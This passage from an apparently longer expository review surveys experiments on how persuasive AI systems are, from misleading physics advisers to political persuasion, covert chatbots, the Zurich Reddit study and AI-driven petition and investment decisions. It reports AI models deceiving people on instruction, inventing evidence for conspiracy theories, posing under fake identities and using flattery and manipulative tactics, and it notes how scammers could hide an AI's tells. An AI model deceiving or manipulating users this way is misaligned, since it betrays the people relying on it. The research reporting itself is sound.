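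Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48% of people to give up a correct answer, and one that had been right four times persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. In Experiment 2, the figures were 89% and 90%, again with no detectable difference.

With feedback, people did learn. The adviser that had always been wrong now persuaded only 21%, not reliably more than chance. But when the adviser that had always been right gave a false fifth answer, it persuaded 67% of the participants it advised to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback protected people from an adviser that lied from the start, but exposed them to one that, roughly as Daniel did, saved its lie for last.

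Conversation also made students more likely to switch answers. Another 217 students in Experiment 3 got only a line stating which answer was correct, with no conversation or argument. Across all conditions, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who talked to the adviser.

People trusted the adviser highly from the first conversation, and their trust fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and gain trust as the adviser proved reliable. The result is worrying because scammers who use AI may not need to spend weeks earning trust in factual advice, although they would still have to earn affection.

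People sometimes noticed that an adviser was unreliable but followed its advice anyway. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser was always wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still took its final piece of advice. They also had trouble telling whether the adviser was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Someone who mistakes a lie for an honest error may distrust that one answer but still trust the adviser.

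The participants had little reason to try hard, because they earned nothing for correct answers and had no emotional stake in billiard balls. They might have checked more carefully if their savings had been at risk, though a frightened or lonely person might check less.

### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, some of the advisers were other participants recruited online. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, AI advisers persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

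A good record also made the AI more persuasive, but had no clear effect for human advisers. An AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people on the final question, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For humans the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often couldn't explain even the correct answers, so being right did little for their credibility. For example, one told a participant that the helium in a balloon makes it defy gravity.

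These advisers were ordinary people arguing about physics at short notice, and nearly half the time they had to argue against their own original answer. The result is therefore not evidence that AI would outdo an experienced scam worker with a script. The championship debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were a much tougher comparison, and AI's lead over them was smaller.

One natural protection against lies is that many people are bad at telling them. The human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for a true answer but only 33% when they argued for a false one, and they did worst with answers they themselves believed were false. The AI persuaded 78% with true answers and 63% with false ones. The experiment was too small to establish that the AI's gap is narrower. If it is, people who detect lies by noticing hesitation or a muddled story will find those cues less helpful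 when an AI is lying.

### Does it help to know that it is an AI?

Participants in Experiment 4 were not told whether their adviser was a human or an AI. At the end, 94% of those who had talked to the AI correctly said that it was one, but 53% of those who had talked to a human also said AI. Treating "AI" answers about humans as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.5, so people could tell the two apart to some extent. Their score on the AI was high in large part because they were inclined to call any adviser an AI. In an equal mix of humans and AIs, they would have been right about 70% of the time.

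They also had easy clues, because the AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and arrived just as quickly. A scammer could remove both clues by telling the model to write briefly and adding a delay.

Knowing that they were talking to an AI gave people little protection. Of those who knew, 69% still took its side on the final question. Eight of the nine who thought it was human did too, but nine people are too few to show a difference between the groups. The weak protection makes sense for questions about physics, since many people regard an AI as a good source on them, and knowing that an AI wrote something doesn't tell the reader whether it is true.

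Learning that a speaker is an AI should matter more when the lie is about who is speaking. If the retired teacher discovered that Daniel was a chatbot, she would have no reason to believe in his trading profits or his affection. Residents who found out that their supposed neighbours' accounts were automated would no longer have the impression that many people had independently reached the same view, though they might still worry about the water. A label saying "AI" would therefore protect people better against romance-baiting than against a false claim from a chatbot they already use and trust.

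Cloned voices and faces pose a different problem because they imitate a particular person. The employee at Arup had to judge whether familiar colleagues were really on the call, not whether a stranger was human. Someone who can usually spot a chatbot's prose has no obvious advantage there. These experiments used only text, so they don't measure how well people detect cloned voices or faces.

### Who resisted, and what worked on them

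The students in the first three experiments also filled in the StP-II. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded. The effect is again modest, but this time the researchers observed the persuasion directly instead of relying on participants' memories.

Need for cognition accounted for most of it. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about the same 3.9 points per standard deviation. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but were persuaded by the adviser just as often. Jones and colleagues conclude that willingness to think through an argument may matter more than expertise. This fits with the adviser's dense, fluent explanations, which took effort to evaluate.

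Among people who started with the correct answer, those who were more confident were harder to mislead. The model predicts that a false argument would persuade 82% of those who were 50% sure and 60% of those who were 90% sure. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these deliberately tricky questions, where 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Of the advisers' tactics, flattery was the most strongly linked to success. A language model labelled the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, and its labels agreed with those of human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. When an AI adviser flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times higher. For someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of switching, that would mean a chance of about 71%.

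However, flattery may not be the cause, because an adviser might compliment people who already seem to be changing their minds. The researchers partly addressed this by looking only at the adviser's first message and controlling for how the participant had opened the conversation, but they did not assign flattery at random. GPT-5, the model in Experiment 4, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for GPT-4.5 in the earlier experiments. Scam workers are trained in "emotional value", which suggests they believe flattery works.

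### Why the truth arrives late

Participants in these experiments received immediate, unambiguous and honest feedback, which victims of fraud do not. In a romance-baiting scam, victims get plenty of feedback for weeks, but the scammers control all of it, including the first small withdrawal. A sensible person who tests the investment with a small sum is checking it as participants checked the adviser's answers, but the scammers control the result. The first honest feedback comes when a large withdrawal fails, after the money has gone.

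Other frauds give their victims no feedback. A donor to a fake charity may never learn that it doesn't exist. A man who gives his password to a caller claiming to be from his bank may lose money months later and never connect the loss to the call.

Political claims are worse in one respect, because people may never learn whether they are true. Nobody can see how a country would have fared under the other candidate. Even when investigators can check a claim, it takes time. Proving that the new treatment plant is safe might take weeks of sampling, and meanwhile some children in a city of that size will fall ill for ordinary reasons, which will look like evidence that the plant is unsafe. Residents then have to decide whether to trust the health department that publishes the results. Participants in the experiments saw the correct answers on their screens and had no such doubts about them.

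The problem also affects honest use of AI, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know and so are badly placed to notice errors. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, participants whose adviser was always wrong accepted its answers less often than other participants accepted true ones, so they had some sense that something was wrong. But by the last question, they trusted their adviser as much as the others trusted theirs. Jones and colleagues suspect that people were sure enough to reject a particular answer but, without outside confirmation, not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

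## Experiments on what people believe after talking with an AI

The questions about billiard balls and probability had correct answers, so the researchers could count how often an adviser misled people. Many beliefs targeted by influence campaigns are opinions or claims too vague to check, so experiments on them usually measure how much a participant's belief changes. The participant rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, has a text conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. The researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, whose members chat about something unrelated or don't chat at all.

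Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 40. Afterwards, the average is 52 among people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 43 in the control group. The effect is 9 points, not 12, because people would have moved 3 points anyway, perhaps just from thinking about the question twice.

Because every participant hears the arguments, this design is good for comparing persuaders but can't show whether a real campaign would reach anyone.

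### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

In the largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes.

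A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what makes an AI persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
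| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Generating at least 12 replies each time and sending the one that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it | 0.4 points |

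The small gain from personal information is surprising, given how much people worry about AI that tailors propaganda to each voter. Two psychological techniques were less persuasive than simply telling the AI to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

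Models persuaded people most when told to use facts. Across instructions, the more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. But many of the extra claims were false. Fact-checking software, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 78% when it was not told to use facts and 62% when it was. GPT-4.5's share fell similarly, from 70% to 56%, in one experiment.

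Falsehoods may accumulate simply because a model is trying to produce 25 facts in nine minutes, without making its argument more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues favour this explanation. When they told one model to use made-up information, it persuaded people no better than before. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gave better evidence. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, false claims brought no additional persuasion.

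If this is right, a political party, for example, could unintentionally spread hundreds of false claims an hour by telling its chatbot to persuade voters with evidence. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. With these settings, 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

Choosing among several replies made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This also matters for misuse, because an operator could run such a model on a laptop, beyond any company's control.

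### Paying people to resist

The participants who accepted false answers about physics had earned nothing for being right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten questions, each with two possible answers. A persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who was paid for succeeding. The researchers warned quiz takers that the advice might not be helpful.

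People working alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the correct answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders who argued for the wrong answer lowered accuracy less, to 62%.

Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude recommended it, but that compliance rate overstates Claude's influence, because people working alone chose it 30% of the time. The drop in accuracy from 70% to 55% is a better measure, and means that Claude led people to miss about one in five of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

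Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Compliance with its misleading arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its truthful arguments showed no clear decline. This looks more hopeful than the experiments in which people without feedback followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. The difference may be that this quiz was easier, so people sometimes knew the answer and could tell that Claude was wrong. Compliance was 60.5% after a question on which Claude argued against the right answer but the quiz taker stayed at least 80% sure of it, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop with human persuaders, which suggests that the drop isn't just due to knowledgeable people resisting any persuader.

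A second experiment used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and added questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The model's misleading arguments reduced participants' accuracy from 75% to 58%.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false.

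One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o agreed and supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation the AI corrected the false claims, and their confidence fell to 10%.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in a theory by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. Arguing for the true side was no more persuasive on average, but it produced more of the largest changes. Belief moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction for 16% of people who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. The experiment had no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who chatted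 about something else.

Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and said they had learned more, when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. Trust in AI rose more among those who heard the case for the theory, so people misled in this way have no bad experience to learn from.

The ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and was about as persuasive. A single instruction to use only accurate arguments had much more effect than the safeguards, cutting the rise in belief to 4.6 points while leaving the effect of debunking about the same. In 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and often it ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts.

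The last experiment compared four newer models. The researchers told them they could invent evidence, but left the companies' safeguards on.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

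GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories despite its instructions, so people who talked to it believed them less. The other three models followed their instructions. In earlier tests by some of the same researchers, the previous version of Claude Opus almost never tried to persuade people on clearly harmful topics, so companies may be treating conspiracy theories as a less serious problem than violence.

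Claude told about half as many falsehoods as Gemini and was at least as persuasive. Costello and colleagues describe how a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker would find little to object to in such statements.

More encouragingly, the corrections at the end of the first experiment left people believing their theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. This shows that the false beliefs were not hard to correct, but the people who had arranged the deception told participants about it right away. Residents in the water campaign would not have that advantage.

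Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory cut the proportion willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by no more than 9 points with any model, and those increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe privately. If so, someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot might not spread it far.

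Age and political outlook did not reliably predict whose beliefs would change. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, while people who used it often were harder to persuade.

### Champion debaters and a slowed-down AI

In a 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The study's four experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants in the UK discussed one of ten policy questions with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

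The researchers tried to make the human side strong. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online volunteers and kept the best. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The top performers in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

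| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers (132) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners (87) | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, which did slightly better than AI did on average. No individual human did better than the AI once the researchers allowed for chance. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

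For their coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims but were not clearly more persuasive.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages reduced its lead over human debaters much more than coaching the debaters did. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

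### What makes the AI persuasive

The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, and how well it understood them about 7 points lower. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This agrees with the 19-model study, and the two results are good grounds for thinking that AI persuades largely by supplying more apparent evidence than a person can.

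The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The limit changed message length, delay and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The coached debaters also matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims, roughly five per conversation compared with its 12.

Confident language may also help explain why AI is persuasive. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than its human rivals, and that these words were associated with greater compliance. But in the debater experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did and still won.

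People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were talking either to a chatbot or to another person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in arguing with it. These were low-stakes matters of opinion, and the effect might be different for a claim that threatens someone's savings.

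If AI persuades people mainly by making many claims, it is hard to resist, because people can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and don't seem to sense which ones are wrong. In the debater experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

The mechanism also limits how far these results apply to fraud. Daniel's question about the retired teacher's knee contains no checkable claims, and a stranger who sent her 300 words in under a second would not pass for a lonely investor. A scammer would have to slow the AI down, which would remove its advantage over expert humans. But the slowed-down AI still matched coached champions, which is more than the labour argument requires.

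### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment measured how much people donated. This matters because in other experiments, how much people's beliefs changed did not predict what they did. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for that charity.

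Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, and their usual work may depend on skills that don't come across in text.

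Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

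This decay would hurt a campaign that spoke to voters in spring about an autumn election, but it would make little difference to a scammer, who needs the victim convinced only until the transfer goes through.

### Eight weeks of passing mentions

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when researchers don't ensure this. They built a chatbot service with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

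For the next eight weeks, the covert group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It could raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. In a survey at the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

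The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.069), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert chatbot changed the share of people who would support payments of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

An obvious explanation is that many people in the covert group never encountered the persuasion. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen one.

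The 0.034 is an average over the whole group, including the 40% who saw nothing. If those people didn't move at all, the average effect on the rest was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations.

But a mention isn't always an argument. The chatbot sometimes brought up the policy without making the case it was supposed to make. Velez and colleagues therefore counted only people who had at least one conversation in which it argued the assigned side. Being in the covert group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, so the better calculation is

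0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067,

or 0.068 with unrounded figures. The method assumes that the secret instructions affected people only through those conversations.

Correcting for exposure doubles the effect, but it is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. If a covert argument had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the whole group would have moved by about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36), five times what the researchers found. The interval around the corrected estimate reaches only 0.136, far below the open conversation's effect.

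More exposure didn't make the chatbot more persuasive either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many chances to persuade them each person would give the chatbot. The third of users predicted to give the most chances went on to have more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as the third predicted to give the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

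The covert arguments were weak. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared while the user was trying to do something else. AI persuasion seems to depend heavily on the volume of claims, so a sentence or two would probably have little effect.

The delay before participants rated the policy probably matters too, since they rated it minutes after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert mention. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect after correcting for exposure was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people were not a random group, so the figure is only suggestive.

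Hidden persuasion can evidently work when the user is already talking about the subject, so secrecy itself doesn't seem to explain why the covert mentions had a smaller effect. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave some users a chatbot with hidden instructions to defend social media's effects on mental health, and gave others a balanced one. They then paid everyone to discuss social media with it. The biased chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert mentions. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to an undetectable 0.03 by the final survey.

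Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push users harder would risk losing customers and being caught by anyone who compared the chatbot's answers with those of other chatbots.

The participants knew they might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. On the other hand, the researchers paid them to have ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which few people have firm opinions. A stronger instruction, or a model trained specifically to persuade, might have had a larger effect.

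### The Reddit experiment

Testing people who don't know they are in a study would remove the first of these problems. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The dispute that followed shows why such tests are rare.

Researchers used AI-run accounts to post 1,783 comments on a Reddit forum over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The accounts had invented identities; 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers counted how often the person who started a thread awarded a "delta", the forum's symbol for a comment that has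 changed their view.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the moderators called it "psychological manipulation", while the researchers replied that the benefits of studying the threat outweigh the risks. The university at first stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

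Reddit banned the accounts and began making legal demands. A university spokesperson says in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results and that the university promised a stricter review process that would involve online communities beforehand.

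The researchers' defence has some merit, because people who have agreed to take part in an experiment may behave differently from people who haven't. But the invented identities were a deception, and a person who confided in a fake assault survivor could feel harmed whatever the study found. The researchers could have tested AI-written arguments without having the AI claim to have survived a trauma.

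According to iAfrica, a draft of the findings reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that users never raised the possibility that an AI had written them. The persuasion figure deserves little weight because it comes from an unpublished draft about a forum whose members ask to have their minds changed, and who award deltas publicly as a courtesy as well as to report a changed belief. The users' silence is more informative because it suggests that AI accounts with made-up lives could take part in an active community for months without anyone raising the alarm, as in the water campaign.

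### When the deceiver chooses the subject

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but thinks it may be harder to turn that ability into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world. The basic income experiment is the best evidence for their view, but its relevance depends on who controls the conversation.

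The experiment applies most directly to a company that secretly instructs its own popular chatbot to favour a policy. Such a company has an audience but must wait for users to bring up a related subject, which they seldom do. Only 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' service concerned the 2026 midterms, even though the experiment ran in August and September of that year. A shift of 1 percentage point could still decide a close election if it were real and the chatbot had enough users. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller shift on a subject that divides the parties.

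It applies less well to planted stories, because a resident who asks a chatbot whether the water is safe has raised the subject herself. None of these experiments measured the effect of an answer that repeats planted material without trying to persuade.

Political campaigns can also start the conversation themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some in the US are experimenting with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. A voter who replies is in a conversation much like the open one in the experiment. Most people presumably won't reply, and those who do may already care about politics and be the hardest to persuade. If 2% of voters had a full conversation and support among them rose by 21 percentage points, overall support would rise by about 0.4 points, less than the covert chatbot's 1 point.

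The same 2% could be enough for a scammer, who needs only a handful of victims. The scammer also chooses the topic and can return to it every day, so once someone has replied, the low exposure that limited the covert chatbot is a much smaller obstacle.

An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved very slightly, or that 2% of people moved by 1.7 standard deviations and the rest not at all. Average support for a policy would change by about the same amount in both cases, but only the second would help a scammer, who looks for the few people who can be strongly persuaded. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between the two.

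The covert chatbot dropped hints, much as Daniel did when he mentioned cryptocurrency in passing for weeks. The result suggests that such hints persuade few people by themselves. In a romance-baiting scam, though, they prepare the victim for an open pitch from someone the victim has come to trust, and the experiment had no equivalent of that. The open conversation's 0.36 doesn't predict how well scams work either, because a participant risks no money by telling a survey that she now supports basic income.

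## Experiments on what people do: signing, giving and investing

To learn how many people an AI could defraud, researchers have to observe what people do, preferably with money. An experiment that records only beliefs could overestimate or underestimate losses. The retired teacher could have believed everything Daniel told her about cryptocurrency and lost nothing if she had never sent a payment. And a man who suspects that a text about an unpaid parking fine is fake may pay the £35 anyway to stop worrying about it.

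### Signing a real petition

The largest experiments on actions concern politics. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two of them, with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. The researchers instructed an AI to persuade participants to sign a petition, without revealing that this was its aim. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling.

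The petitions were real and came from organisations such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust. To sign, people had to open a separate web page, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, which is a much stricter test than asking in a survey whether they would sign.

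Talking to the persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used instructions designed to get people to act, which probably explains some of the increase. But the effect of instructions to give facts about the issue, which both experiments used, also rose from about 12 points to 16, so newer models or different petitions may have contributed too.

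The AI had less effect on actions that took money or effort. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. The AI raised the average gift by 8p, or 4.9% of the bonus. Participants could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p. This effect was no longer detectable when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. At the end, participants could redirect the donations to a different charity at no cost to themselves, and the AI made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to stay with the original organisation.

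### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Participants also rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation, so the researchers could check whether the AIs that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive AI (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), and the correlation between a version's effect on opinion and its effect on signing was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was detectably different from zero.

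Fifteen versions of the AI in the first experiment and eight in the second are very few for estimating a correlation. The 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from about −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, so a fairly strong relation could have gone unnoticed. Each of the 15 versions also talked to only about 430 people, few enough for chance to shift its measured effect on signing by several percentage points. And because the correlation compares versions of the AI rather than individuals, a person who comes to support a petition may still be more likely to sign it.

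The results for factual information are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but the two were equally effective at getting people to sign. In the second experiment, facts were the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and asking them for gradually larger commitments raised it by 20.6. A version that could combine all the strategies had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points.

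The pattern was similar for how much people said they had learned. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, this had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in opinion but −0.15 with the effect on signing. The first correlation suggests that 15 versions were enough to reveal a strong relation where there was one.

However, the strategies may have differed too little in their effect on signing for anything to predict that effect well. The best strategy collected only about one and a half times as many extra signatures as the worst, whereas the effects on opinion varied more than tenfold. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to getting people to act may be starting the conversation rather than choosing the right technique. These participants were paid to talk to the AI. Velez and colleagues found with their covert chatbot that persuasion has far less effect when nobody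 arranges the conversation.

The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, but it increased signing mostly among those who had. Suppose a woman rates her support for a petition at 2 out of 7. The AI gives her some good facts and she moves to 4, which is still too low for her to sign. Her neighbour, who was already at 6 but had not signed, does so when the AI suggests it, with no change of opinion. The researchers did not plan this analysis of the first experiment in advance, but the pattern is plausible because supporters are easier to persuade to act than opponents are.

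If the same holds for influence campaigns, the accounts spreading the water rumour could do most of their damage by getting already anxious parents to act, and that damage might barely show up in an opinion poll. Scammers may benefit too, since they can look for people who already want to invest. The petition experiments don't test this, because people who sign a petition for a charity they agree with are not making a mistake.

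AI changes opinions largely by making many factual claims, which a scammer posing as a lonely investor can't do without giving himself away. But if facts matter less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions, this restriction may hinder the scammer less than the opinion experiments imply. AI also outperformed professional canvassers at getting donations in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

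### A dollar in an investment wallet

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues comes closer to financial fraud. It consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- an AI, Gemini 3 Pro, with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics to achieve it
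- the same AI with the hidden goal but no mention of such tactics, and instructions not to deceive or invent information
- no AI, only cards with arguments that favoured one side.

In the finance experiments, participants believed they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided a hypothetical $1,000 between two invented funds, one stable and one risky. They then either had at least five exchanges with the AI or read the cards, and divided the money again. The AI and the cards each promoted one of the funds.

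Participants then made a decision about real money. They received an extra dollar (£1 in the UK, ₹60 in India) in an "Investment Wallet" and could keep it or invest some or all of it in the mix of funds they had just chosen. The researchers told them that a replay of past market data would decide the result. If the mix gained more than 5%, the invested money would double. If it lost more than 5%, the money would halve. Otherwise it would stay the same. Participants took a short quiz to check that they understood. The researchers explained afterwards that there was no replay.

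| Outcome in the finance experiments | AI told to manipulate | AI with only a hidden goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
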